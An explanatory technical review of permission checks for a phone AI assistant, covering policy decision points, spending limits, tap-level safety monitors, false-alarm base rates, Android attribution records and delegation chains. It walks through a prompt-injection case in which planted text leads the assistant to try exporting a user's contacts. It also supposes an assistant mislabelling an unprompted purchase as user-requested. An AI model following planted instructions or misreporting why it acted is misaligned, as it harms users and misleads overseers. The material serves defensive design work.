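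The results for data theft are strong, but Muruaga wrote the rules for each test domain and corrected them before the final runs, and all the cases are synthetic. An attack that reads data in one session and sends it in the next gets through, because the history covers only one session.

For Mara's errand, the assistant must read Sam's number and then send a message, a pair of actions that a careful policy author would forbid. Muruaga lets the declared task lift the ban on a particular pair before the session starts. But lifting the ban so the assistant can message Sam also lets it message the stranger, since both messages are of the same type. A narrower condition must then distinguish the two, for instance a declared task that names Sam's conversation as the only permitted destination.

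### Fixed rules or a language model as judge

Fixed rules are predictable. If they allow an order on Monday, they allow the same order on Tuesday, provided the totals are the same, and a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone. To measure how consistent a language model is, Gong and colleagues had one write rules for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the versions scored 0.76 overall, 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning.

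Fixed rules are also fast to apply. In Muruaga's measurements on an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds, not counting time spent on the language model or the network.

A model has an advantage over a fixed rule in cases that the rule's author did not foresee. If the shop has no semi-skimmed milk and the assistant proposes oat milk, a fixed rule might refuse because the product isn't listed, while a model could consider whether Mara would accept it. But planted text that fools the assistant may also fool the model judging its actions. That model is safer if it reads only Mara's own words, but then it has less information about the case.

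In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, CSAgent's lower attack rates support writing rules before the task rather than during it. They don't show that a phone can do without a language model, because both systems use one. CSAgent had a stronger model write the rules in advance, and it still uses a model to match each request to a purpose.

One sensible design has a model interpret Mara's request before it reads anything from outside, then has fixed code decide on each action. A model could also review individual actions, as long as it can only make the decision stricter by changing "allow" to "ask" or "deny". If that model were fooled, it could annoy Mara or allow actions that the fixed rules already permit, but it could not extend the assistant's authority.

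Someone other than Mara still has to write the fixed rules. The apps in the AndroidWorld test needed about 150 purpose-specific policies each. Gong and colleagues use a language model to generate these policies for developers to review, but for apps operated through the screen this requires the source code. Muruaga's lists are much shorter, with three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences for each domain, but writing them takes expert judgement, and two security teams might produce different lists. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that instead learn a user's preferences from her earlier choices, or apply her standing rules first and ask her about the rest.

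For Mara, the decision point would probably combine cautious defaults from its supplier, developers' descriptions of what their functions do, and the details in her request, which are the shop, the 60 euros and Sam. The defaults should take priority over the developers' descriptions, because a shop that wants fewer interruptions could class its own order function as harmless. CSAgent, however, assumes that apps are trustworthy.

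### Mara's errand, step by step

With the designs combined, the decision point would answer the assistant's proposals as follows.

| Proposed action | Spent before | Deciding reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order eleven items for 54.00 euros | 0.00 | Within the limit, but purchases need confirmation | Ask, then allow |
| Order more coffee for 9.00 euros | 54.00 | The total would be 63.00 euros | Deny |
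| Send four hundred contacts to a stranger | 54.00 | Nothing in the grant covers it | Deny |

For the first order, the decision point finds that the stop switch is off, a rule for grocery orders exists, the shop and address are right, and the price of 54 euros is below the limit of 60. The purchase is hard to undo, so Mara gets a request to confirm it. Under AADP, the decision point evaluates the order again after she approves it, in case someone has used the stop switch or the money has been used for something else in the meantime. It then reserves 54 euros, saves a record and sends the permission, with a deadline. The enforcement point places the order and reports the result.

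The decision point has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise the assistant and its sub-agent could propose orders at the same moment, each find 60 euros available, and together spend 108. The same running total would also stop the last of three 25-euro orders, because only 10 euros would remain.

The coffee order would be harmless on its own, but it takes the errand to 63 euros. The decision point denies it and can tell the assistant that 6 euros remain, which may be enough for a smaller packet. AADP requires checking argument limits before asking the user, and the same reasoning applies to budgets, since Mara has already answered the question with "at most 60 euros". She can still raise the limit, but that changes her grant and should look different on screen from confirming a purchase. Armesto and Kolb treat the cap less strictly. In their example, a travel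 assistant with a cap on extra fares asks about an increase close to the cap and needs approval for anything above it. Their proposal is conceptual, with no tests.

A spending limit on each errand does not limit the total. If the assistant could open five errands, each with its own 60 euros, it could spend 300. Wei and Xiong therefore add an overall budget for the user, from which every errand must draw.

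The decision point rejects sending the contacts because the grant allows only one message, to Sam, about a delivery. There is no reason to ask Mara to approve it, since she has never requested anything like it.

Even when the decision point answers every request correctly, the shop's app may freeze just after the assistant places the order. The shop may or may not have received it, and a second attempt could bring two deliveries. Saha forbids a retry unless the enforcement point can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Wei and Xiong count the money as spent until the shop confirms the outcome. If the shop accepts a reference number with each order, it can recognise the duplicate itself.

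### When the price changes after the check

Suppose Mara confirms the order at 54 euros, but a discount ends and the basket's price rises to 61 euros before the assistant completes the purchase. The check was correct when it ran, but the purchase now breaks her limit. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains the classic version, in which a program checks a file by name and then opens whatever file has that name. An attacker can make the name point to a different file between those two steps. Similarly, the contents and price of "the basket" can change while the name stays the same.

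An approval to "order what is in the basket" would therefore cover the purchase at 61 euros. Muruaga prevents this by tying each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the type of action, its target and its parameters. If any of them changes, so does the fingerprint. Each approval works only once. When the assistant proposes the order at 61 euros, the fingerprint no longer matches the one Mara approved, so the decision point judges the order again and denies it because it exceeds the 60-euro budget. At 56 euros the order would be within budget, but Mara would have to confirm again.

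The fingerprint only helps if the price is among the parameters. Suppose the shop's function takes only a basket number. That number stays the same when the price changes, so the fingerprint still matches and the shop charges 61 euros. The call needs to include the total Mara approved, and the shop has to compare it with the price at the moment of sale.

In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), the server makes such a comparison by hashing the relevant state, here the basket and its price, at the first check and again when the order arrives. If the hashes differ, the server refuses the order and returns a fixed error code, so that the assistant can repeat the check and obtain a new approval. This needs the shop's cooperation. With screen automation, the phone can at best reread the total just before the final tap, if it can read the screen reliably, and the price could still change between the reading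 and the tap.

The flaw is common in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that it was found in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tested three remedies: rewriting the user's request so that the agent avoids risky sequences, monitoring the sequence of calls, and combining the check and the use into one function. According to the review, the three together reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. Rewriting and monitoring leave the price check and the purchase as separate steps. A single function that orders the basket only if it still costs 54 euros would close the gap for Mara, but only the shop can provide it.

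## Can the check tell what an action will do?

The rules described so far compare values, such as a price or a recipient, with what Mara allowed. A tap contains no such values, so some component has to work out what the tap will do before any rule can apply.

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to pay Sam back 30 euros for dinner. If her payment app exposes a function for this, the assistant proposes a call with Sam's account as the payee and 30.00 euros as the amount, and the decision point compares both with her request. If the app exposes no such function, the assistant eventually proposes a tap 540 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 1,810 from the top. That tap would also send Sam 30 euros, but the proposal doesn't include the payee or the amount.

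### Reading a tap

The enforcement point must infer which button the tap will hit, whether that button moves the money or only opens a confirmation, and which payee and amount the app will use. It can draw on the screenshot, which shows what is where the tap will land. It can also use the accessibility text, the description of buttons and fields that apps supply for screen readers, which gives exact labels and numbers. The history shows how the assistant reached this screen, including which payee it picked several screens earlier.

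A small error in the position of a tap can reverse its meaning. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), who describe a check for phone taps in *CORA*, give the example of a "Cancel" button beside one marked "Confirm Transfer". When they had the model score only the situation, without seeing the proposed tap, the model did worse at every setting they tried.

Button labels can mislead too. In Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation, while "Share" shares the file at once (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026, *MobileGrail*). According to *VeriSafe Agent* (2025), reviews before an action are often inaccurate because the reviewer has to predict the outcome. *VeriSafe Agent* instead deduces the answer from logical rules, without relying on a model's judgement.

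*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) had five models rate the impact of recorded phone tasks as minimal, moderate or significant. None agreed with the human raters as much as 60% of the time, and the models often overestimated the impact. One rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. Those models are long out of date, but the human raters also disagreed with one another, and a better model won't remove that disagreement.

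### MobileGrail

MobileGrail is a separate model that reviews each action a screen-operating assistant proposes. It runs on the phone, because a check in the cloud would send every screen, including payments and medical records, to someone else's server. For each proposal it receives the user's request, the screenshot, the accessibility text, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a short written record of the task. It doesn't receive the assistant's reasoning.

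The model decides whether an action is itself unsafe, meaning that it would do something the user hasn't authorised or a safety policy forbids, and whether to block it. It must block any action it judges unsafe. It may also block an earlier action, once the evidence shows that the steps are heading towards such harm.

In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Daniel 30 dollars. At step 2 the assistant finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp. At step 6 it selects a recipient with a different number. No money has moved, so this action is still safe in itself, but nothing in the request explains it, and MobileGrail may block from here on. At step 8 the assistant taps "Send", which opens a confirmation. Tapping "Confirm" at step 9 would transfer the money, so MobileGrail has to block by then. Nobody could tell beforehand that "Send" would open a confirmation, so Zhang and colleagues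 don't count it as an error if the model classifies that tap as unsafe.

Earlier checks used one label for both decisions. If a model is trained to label opening a banking app "unsafe" because a theft followed, it will also stop people who open the app to pay their rent. If it is trained only on the final tap, it cannot intervene earlier.

By step 6, the screen with Daniel's number is no longer among the three most recent steps, so the model depends on its written record. The first part of the record lists what the user authorised, including details the assistant looked up for her. The second part lists instructions that came from the screen, and the planted line about Mara's contacts would go there. Zhang and colleagues tested this record on 35 pairs of matching steps, in which the user had authorised only one step. With the full record, a version of the model judged both steps correctly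 in 22 pairs. Without the part on authorisation, it did so in 7.

To train such a model, the researchers needed to know what each tap did. They set up 32 apps, including 22 imitations of products such as Gmail and Uber, with backend software that logged every change. Other models generated attacks, an assistant encountered them, and the logs showed which tap caused the damage. Together with harmless tasks, these runs produced 21,605 steps.

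Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large cloud model, then wrote the task record, the reasoning and both decisions for each step, using long instructions and worked examples. A small model of about two billion parameters learned to reproduce these answers from a much shorter prompt. A second stage trained the small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions with points. A correct decision about whether to block earned two points at a harmful tap and one at an ordinary step, and a wrong decision lost the same number. The decision scored zero at steps where blocking was optional.

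The test set, MobileVeto, has 210 recorded tasks that end in harm. Each is paired with a harmless version in which the user authorised the same operation or the forbidden content is gone. Nine of the apps never appeared in training.

| Model | Harmful actions caught | Harmless tasks stopped at least once | Median delay per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.11 s |
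| Small model before training | 64.5% | 75.7% | Not reported |
| MobileGrail, both training stages | 76.2% | 15.7% | Not reported |
| MobileGrail, first stage, short reasoning, compressed for a phone | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.70 s |

"Caught" means the model both labelled the action unsafe and blocked it. The fully trained version let 20.3% of harmful actions through, so it stopped nearly 80% in some way. It did about as well on unfamiliar apps (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%), which is encouraging because no training set will include every app on Mara's phone.

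The paper's headline figures of 76.2% and 4.7 seconds come from different versions. The faster one needs 3.67 GiB of memory on a high-end phone chip. A smaller model needs only 1.10 GiB, but its uncompressed versions caught fewer than 60% of harmful actions. The delay applies to every action, so an errand with forty taps would take about three minutes longer. That may be bearable while the assistant works in the background, but less so if Mara is waiting for a taxi.

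Zhang and colleagues also tested MobileGrail as a guard for a working assistant on 110 tasks containing attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, though partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because each block came with an explanation that let the assistant carry on. On the same benchmark, an unguarded assistant running on GPT-6-Luna completed 67 tasks, and only two attacks fully succeeded, so switching to a better assistant may bring some of the same benefit.

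Checking function calls instead of taps also makes it possible to keep an attacker's text away from the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check for the company's coding assistant in which the model that approves actions receives only the user's messages and the proposed calls. Web pages and other results never reach that model, so text planted in them can't persuade it to approve an action. A check on taps has to read the screen, where an attacker can also write. MobileGrail is trained to treat on-screen text as evidence and never as permission, which is weaker protection than keeping the text out. The attacks in its tests targeted the assistant, so they don't show how well MobileGrail would resist an attack on itself.

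### One policy at several checkpoints

Mara's limits should have the same effect whichever route the assistant takes. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this for software agents on a computer, using Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept an action in four places, all of which use the same decision point. Shaw sent 1,540 test cases through the first place and compared the other three with it on the cases they could also present.

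| Place of checking | Information available there | Cases compared | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's own code | All arguments, but no network destination | Baseline | 39.5 ms |
| Gateway in front of an MCP server | Tool name and arguments; the caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings | 345 | 91.8 ms |
| Proxy on the network path | Destination and the main fields of the request | 1,173 | 54.7 ms |
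| Hook that a coding agent runs before each call | Tool name and input as the agent reports them, sometimes a file path or web address | 347 | 43.9 ms |

In all 1,865 comparisons, the same policy produced the same decision, the same reasons and a matching record. In five further cases, the hook's software failed on an unusual value before querying the decision point, so the hook produced no decision. Depending on a setting, Oathpost then either refused the call without recording a decision or left it to the coding agent's own permission step.

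The agreement covers only cases that a place could present. Of the 1,540 cases, the gateway couldn't present 1,195 and the hook couldn't present 1,188, mostly because of how Shaw had set up the tests. The software's own limits accounted for 317 of the gateway's missing cases and 331 of the hook's. When no destination arrives, Oathpost treats a rule about destinations as not applicable, so the rule blocks nothing. A 60-euro limit would also block nothing on a route that doesn't pass on the price, unless the decision point refuses calls without one.

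Matching decisions can also hide a fault. When Shaw deliberately dropped the arguments from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases because no rule applied there depended on them. Only comparing the requests themselves revealed the missing arguments.

This is one system, tested by its developer on synthetic cases, and none of the four places reads a phone screen. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) does cover graphical interfaces. Its software translates each click, command or function call into a common description of its effect before applying the policy, so two routes to the same effect get the same decision. But an approval for one route doesn't carry over to another, because the second may fill in different default values.

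The translation works only for routes that somebody has listed in advance, and the reference version lists 60. Zhu and Wang don't attempt to infer what an arbitrary program will do. For a phone, someone would have to describe the relevant buttons in every app, or a model would again have to interpret the screen.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, and that a check stops 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 proposed actions, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The check stops 95 of the harmful ones and 1,998 of the harmless ones, or about 21 harmless actions for each harmful one.

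*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models, calls this mistake the base-rate fallacy. People judge a detector by its scores and overlook how rare the bad event is. With the same 95% and 2%, the ratio changes as follows.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmless actions stopped per harmful one |
|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 210 |

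Test sets usually contain far more harm than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of the detector's alarms were right in one set of runs, 87% of which had failed. It warns that most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates.

There is little evidence on how often an assistant's taps on a real phone are harmful. In two collections of ordinary phone tasks, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues found that 7.80% and 1.86% had at least moderate impact. Most of those were presumably things a user would want, such as sending a message, so harm should be much rarer. If Mara's assistant made 500 taps a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a harmful tap every two weeks. Few people would probably keep such an assistant, so the last row of the table may be closer to the truth.

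False alarms also add up over an errand. If a check wrongly stops 2% of harmless taps and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 55% of harmless errands that take forty taps.

The 2% is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely with the test. Feng and colleagues report that CORA intervened needlessly in 0.42% of cases on a set of harmless tasks and 19.23% on a set of harmful ones. On another public test, its false-alarm rate was 53.92%. MobileGrail's 15.7% comes from harmless tasks that closely resemble harmful ones, so everyday tasks should trigger fewer false alarms. The rate can also change with the assistant. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, false alarms tripled when a threshold set for one agent was applied to another. A phone maker would therefore have to measure the rate again after each major update to its assistant.

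CORA lets the user choose a risk budget, such as allowing at most 1% of the actions it carries out to be harmful. But if only one in 1,000 of the assistant's proposed actions is harmful, a phone with no check already meets that budget. The user would have to choose a figure well below the base rate of harmful actions, which she has no way of knowing.

Anthropic's check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a check with those rates would stop about five harmless actions for each harmful one. How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens next. Usually the assistant just tries another way, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The check began with a quick filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of calls and missed 6.6% of the bad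 cases. A slower second look at the flagged calls removed most of the false alarms but let more bad cases through.

Retrying works less well on a phone. If the check wrongly stops a tap on a product, the assistant can search again, but an app may have only one "Pay" button. The task then fails unless Mara approves the payment, and people tire of frequent requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

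Sending fewer actions to the check would help more than a modest gain in its accuracy. Suppose simple rules clear 950 of every 1,000 actions, such as scrolling or opening a product page, and the harmful one is among the remaining 50. The same check then stops about one harmless action for each harmful one. But this only works if simple rules can recognise harmless taps, and the two Dropbox buttons show how easily a rule based on labels could go wrong.

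### More functions and fewer taps

Much of this difficulty would disappear if apps exposed more functions, because ordinary code could then check the payee and the amount without a model reading Mara's screen. An app wouldn't need a function for everything, since the assistant could browse the shop by tapping and use functions only to pay or send messages, where mistakes do the most harm. But to enforce this, the phone would still have to recognise when a tap would make a payment, unless the app itself refused payments the assistant made by tapping.

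Many apps will not expose such functions. Building and maintaining them is a lot of work for a small team that rarely updates its app. A shop that earns money from advertisements and suggestions on its screens also has a reason to keep customers, or their assistants, there. Google built Computer Control to work without the developer's help, so assistants will probably tap most in apps that lack these functions. In those apps, the phone must rely on an uncertain reading of the screen or leave the last tap to Mara, as Gemini does at the checkout.

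## How is it recorded who started an action and how far it was passed on?

Even when a check identifies an action correctly, the action doesn't show who asked for it. An order for eleven items looks the same whether Mara requested it this morning, a schedule from last spring triggered it or a sub-agent decided on it alone. This history has to be available to the decision point before the action takes effect, and Mara may need it later if she finds a charge she doesn't recognise.

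### What Android records

On Android, an assistant can attach a short note, called an attribution, to each function call to record what prompted it. Google's Android Developers page *AppInteractionAttribution* defines three types. "User query" means the call came directly from a user's request, and "user scheduled" means it came from a task the user had scheduled. Everything else is "other", for which the assistant must supply its own label. The note can also include a link to the original interaction, so that Mara could go from an entry in her privacy settings to the conversation in which she asked for groceries.

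When a call ends, Android adds a row to an access history. Liao created the database table for this history in 2025, in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*. In that version of the code, the values in each row come from different places. The Android on Mara's phone may differ in detail.

| Column | Origin of the value |
|---|---|
| Assistant's package name | Part of the request; the system server validates it |
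| Target app's package name | Part of the request; Android uses it to find the app |
| Time of the call | Android's library code adds it inside the assistant's own process |
| Duration | The system server measures it |
| Interaction type, custom label, link | The assistant declares them |
| Thread, which groups related calls | The assistant declares it |

Android therefore establishes which assistant called which app, but only the assistant supplies the reason for the call. An assistant could label an unprompted purchase as a user query, and nothing in the documented interface would check the label. If the assistant sends no attribution, Liao's code leaves those columns empty. The link is also weak evidence, because it opens a conversation in the assistant's own app. If the app's developer deletes or changes that conversation, Android has only the link and no copy of the original.

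The table has no column for the function's name, its arguments or whether the call succeeded. If the assistant sent one message to Sam and another to a stranger, the two rows could differ only in their time and duration. The table also records only function calls, so an order that the assistant places by tapping does not appear in it.

No column records a sub-agent or the delegation depth, which is the number of hand-overs between the user and the actor. An assistant could write "depth 2" in the custom label. But according to Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution.Builder*, Android accepts a custom label only with the type "other", so the assistant could not also use the more informative type "user query".

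Google has since changed the interface. The public version of the attribution has no way to set a thread, but an assistant can group its function calls in a session, a feature introduced in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface. Google suggests using a session to track all the relevant actions in a conversation. That could make Mara's errand easier to reconstruct, though the assistant still chooses which calls to group. The session has no defined field for a sub-agent either.

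Android already has a better record of hand-overs for some sensitive data. When a speech recogniser uses the microphone for another app, it can name that app as the next recipient. According to Android Developers, the source of the data then checks that every app in the chain has permission and records the access for all of them in sequence. A similar chain could record assistants' actions, but it would have to include programs that aren't apps on the phone, such as Mara's sub-agent in the cloud.

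### Writing down the chain

Web services have a standard way to write such a chain. Many use OAuth, which lets a program prove its permission with a piece of data called a token instead of the user's password. RFC 8693, a 2020 extension of OAuth, describes how a program can exchange one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the assistant gets a token in Mara's name, so the shop can't tell it from Mara. A delegation token names Mara as the subject and identifies the assistant as the actor in a field called "act".

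If the assistant then passes the order to its sub-agent, the sub-agent can obtain a new token with the earlier "act" field nested inside its own:

```
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "order-groceries",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field holds the current actor and the inner one holds the previous actor, so this token means the sub-agent is acting for Mara and received the work from the assistant. The depth is 2 because there are two "act" fields.

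The chain grows only when somebody exchanges a token. If the assistant gives the sub-agent a copy of its own token, the shop receives a token that names the assistant but not the sub-agent, and the depth appears to be 1. RFC 8693 also requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational. Under the standard, a shop that distrusts Mara's assistant would therefore have no reason to refuse an order that the assistant had passed to a sub-agent.

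Authenticated delegation adapts these identity protocols to AI agents. Zhou and Zhang describe it as a way to link the user, the agent and what the agent may do. In a 2025 proposal by Tobin South and colleagues, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third refers to both and sets out what the user has delegated. The shop could then check that Mara had authorised this particular agent to buy groceries. AIP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, goes further and ties each signed credential to a specific call.

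A signature shows which key signed a statement, so it can establish that Mara's phone delegated grocery shopping to her assistant. The assistant's signature on a particular order doesn't prove that the order matches what she asked for, because the assistant would sign with the same key if it had been fooled.

### Authority that can only shrink

Recording the chain would be of little use if each new participant could acquire fresh powers. Under the rule of attenuation, authority may shrink but never grow when somebody passes it on. If S0 is Mara's authority, S1 the assistant's and S2 the sub-agent's, the rule is

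S2 ⊆ S1 ⊆ S0,

where ⊆ means "is part of, or equal to". For the grocery errand, the sets could be:

- S0: everything Mara can do on her phone
- S1: searching the shop's catalogue, one order of up to 60 euros there, and one message to Sam
- S2: searching the shop's catalogue, and one order of up to 60 euros there

Sending four hundred contacts to a stranger is in S0, since Mara may do that herself, but it isn't in S1 or S2, so the decision point needs the whole chain. If the request carried only Mara's name, the decision point would check it against S0 and allow it.

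Some tokens enforce attenuation mathematically. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes CAPMAS, which uses macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014. A macaroon comes with a code that its issuer computes from a secret key. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key for a hash of the restriction:

c1 = H(c0, "only this shop")
c2 = H(c1, "at most 60 euros")

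The assistant passes on the two restrictions and c2, but not the earlier codes. The sub-agent can add a third restriction in the same way. To remove the 60-euro limit, it would need c1, which it can't calculate from c2. The issuer knows the original secret, so it can repeat the calculation and reject a token with a missing restriction. The assistant can restrict a token without contacting the issuer, which is convenient when it starts several sub-agents. However, if the assistant also hands over c0 or c1, the sub-agent can remove the 60-euro limit.

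A person or a program still has to choose the restrictions. In one system that Zhou and Zhang describe, software matches the meaning of the task with the available permissions. The software might give the sub-agent more permissions than it needs, but it can't give more than the assistant has if each token can only narrow the permissions passed on. The restrictions must also keep their meaning between systems. If the shop's tokens distinguish only "may order" from "may not order", Mara's 60-euro limit is lost when the token reaches the shop.

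Spending needs a further rule, because two sub-agents with limits of 60 euros each would both satisfy S2 ⊆ S1 but could together spend 120. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the amount an agent keeps plus the amounts it reserves for its sub-agents never exceed what it has left. For example, the assistant could reserve 40 euros for one sub-agent and 15 for the other, and keep 5.

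Tripathi and colleagues designed their rules for company software, where one agent often calls another. At every hand-over, the receiving agent gets only the tools and data that both agents may use, and the smaller of the two budgets. This is safe but sometimes awkward, because people build specialised agents to have tools that general ones lack. Under this rule, Mara's sub-agent could use a special catalogue search only if her assistant also had permission.

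### Approval anywhere on the path

An assistant could also avoid a required confirmation by handing work to a sub-agent. Suppose Mara's assistant must ask her before every purchase, but the sub-agent has no such rule. If only the rules of the agent currently acting counted, the assistant could skip asking her by having the sub-agent place the order.

Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by treating approval as a requirement of the whole path. Let Hi(a) be true if the rules for participant *i* require approval for action *a*. For a path with participants 0 to *k*, the requirement is

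H(a) = H0(a) or H1(a) or … or Hk(a).

Delegation provably can't bypass the approval. The procedure starts with the first participant's approval requirement and combines it with each later one along the path using "or", so once the result is true, no later requirement can make it false. The procedure checks this result before releasing the action, so the action can't proceed unless the path has the necessary approval.

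The token in the earlier example has enough information to apply this rule, but a shop that follows RFC 8693 ignores the nested actor, so the decision point on Mara's phone would have to apply the rule instead.

The proof also depends on a complete path. If the assistant, whose rules require approval, is missing from the list, its requirement is missing too. Tripathi and colleagues express this kind of problem as a bound:

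P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given the right facts).

Their proofs concern only the last term. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and 86.9% of tasks were completed. They use the bound to interpret the remaining failures, since a system can enforce its rules correctly and still receive a wrong description of the data or the tool. On a phone, failing to record a sub-agent would be one such error.

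### Two records from one errand

Suppose Mara's assistant lets the sub-agent complete the order as well as search for products. The sub-agent chooses eleven items and requests the order through the assistant. Meanwhile, the assistant reads the planted line in the sub-agent's results and proposes to send Mara's contacts to a stranger. A full record of the two actions could look like this.

| Field | Grocery order | Contacts |
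|---|---|---|
| Initiating principal | Mara | Mara |
| Trigger | Her request at 18:02 | Her request at 18:02 |
| Chain | Mara → assistant → sub-agent | Mara → assistant |
| Depth | 2 | 1 |
| Action and arguments | Order eleven items for 54.00 euros, to Mara's address | Send four hundred contacts to an unknown address |
| Target app | Shop | Messaging app |
| Source of the instruction | Mara's request | Text on the coffee page, which the sub-agent returned |
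| Grant | Groceries at this shop, up to 60 euros | None |
| Approval | Mara confirmed 54.00 euros at 18:09 | None |
| Decision | Allowed | Denied |
| Outcome | Shop accepted the order | No message sent |

Both chains begin with Mara, and both are accurate. Without her request, neither program would have read the coffee page. But she never asked anyone to send her contacts anywhere. The chain doesn't capture this because it records only who handed work to whom, so the record needs a separate field for the source of the instruction.

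Recording only one source per action may still be too coarse. In the grocery order, the spending limit comes from Mara, most of the items come from last week's order, and a replacement for her usual coffee comes from a product page. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks the origin of each sensitive argument. With this check, the phone could accept a number for the message to Sam if it came from Mara's contacts and refuse one from a web page. Zhou and Zhang treat a trusted directory, such as a contact list, as evidence of who the authorised recipient is.

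The source is hard to fill in. The phone can record what Mara typed or said and which text the assistant received. But once a language model has read both, nobody can prove from a log which sentence led to the proposal. The phone also can't trace the planted line to the coffee page unless the sub-agent reports it. Without that report, the phone can record only that the proposal followed a message from the sub-agent and matched nothing Mara had requested. This is enough to deny the export, but it doesn't identify the page responsible.

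### Limits on depth

A maximum depth is easy to enforce if the chain is complete. Tripathi and colleagues' system checks a path's depth before its tools or approvals, and rejects any path that exceeds the limit. It starts counting at the first agent, so Mara's sub-agent would be at depth 1, but it would be at depth 2 if counting started with Mara. Phone makers would have to agree on where to start counting, or the same setting would allow different chains on different phones.

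The depth limit mainly prevents runaway delegation. A shopping agent might ask a price agent for help, and the price agent might ask the shopping agent in turn, and so on. Attenuation wouldn't stop this loop, because it allows authority to stay the same at every step. The depth limit ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

Short chains also leave fewer chances to lose a detail of the request. If each hand-over preserved all of Mara's conditions 98% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would survive two hand-overs in 96% of cases and five in 90%. The 98% is only an assumption, but the risk of losing a condition grows with every hand-over unless software passes on the exact limits separately from the conversation.

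Depth doesn't measure risk, however. In Mara's errand, the legitimate grocery order is at depth 2 and the attempted theft of contacts is at depth 1, so a limit of 1 would block the order but not the theft. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many sub-agents work side by side, so an assistant could send Mara's shopping history to fifty of them without going beyond depth 2.

Depth is more useful when combined with the kind of action. A phone might let sub-agents at depth 3 search public catalogues, allow purchases down to depth 2 with Mara's confirmation, and limit direct access to contacts to depth 1. If a task needed a longer chain, the sub-agents could return their suggestions to the assistant, which would then propose the action itself. The decision point would then evaluate a request from a known actor, although the suggestions could still contain planted text.

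The count becomes unreliable when part of the work happens in the cloud. Suppose Mara's assistant sends the search to its developer's servers, and the developer passes it to another company's agent, which calls a third agent. Mara's phone receives one answer over one connection, and Android records the assistant's package name. The recorded depth is 1, even though two more agents handled the search. A strict limit on depth could make this worse by encouraging developers to hide their sub-agents behind one service.

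The service could send a signed list of everyone involved, and Mara could hold the company to it later. But her phone couldn't check that the list was complete, so it should treat any depth a cloud service reports as a minimum.

Keeping credentials away from the agents limits the damage. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems, MiniScope and SUDP, that leave the credentials with an intermediary. In SUDP, the intermediary checks the user's approval and carries out only the operation that matches it. If such a component on the phone held Mara's shop login, a hidden sub-agent could influence the order but couldn't place one without a check on the phone. The recorded depth would still be wrong, but the 60-euro limit would hold. This doesn't protect information that has already left the phone, so any hidden agent that receives Mara's shopping history can read it, and her phone will have no record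 of that.

### Schedules, suggestions and shared phones

As part of Mara's errand, the assistant messages Sam later, when the groceries arrive. This message isn't an immediate response to a query, and Mara didn't schedule it for a particular time, so one developer might label it "user query" and another "user scheduled". Mara therefore couldn't compare two assistants by the label alone. She would learn more from the link to her original request.

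With a standing instruction, the trigger and the original request can be months apart. If Mara asked in March for milk every Monday, she is still the initiating principal of an order in December. The record should include both dates and the version of the instruction that the assistant followed. It should also show when the assistant last checked details that can change. Zhou and Zhang note that a changed contact can invalidate a message that is already waiting. If Sam gets a new number after Mara makes her request but before the groceries arrive, the old number will be wrong by the time the message goes out.

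Some assistants may also act without a request. Suppose Mara's assistant works out from her past orders that she must be short of coffee and buys some. Unless she had told it to keep her supplied, which would be a standing instruction, the assistant started the chain and the record should name it as the initiating principal. The depth should then stay blank, because 0 stands for Mara's own tap. Android has no separate type for such an action, so it belongs under "other", with a label the developer makes up. A developer could instead call it a user query to make it look more welcome.

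The phone could test that claim against its own records. If an assistant reports a query at three in the morning, but nobody has spoken to it or typed anything since the previous evening, the label is probably false. This check would catch the crudest mislabelling, but it wouldn't show that the action matched a real request.

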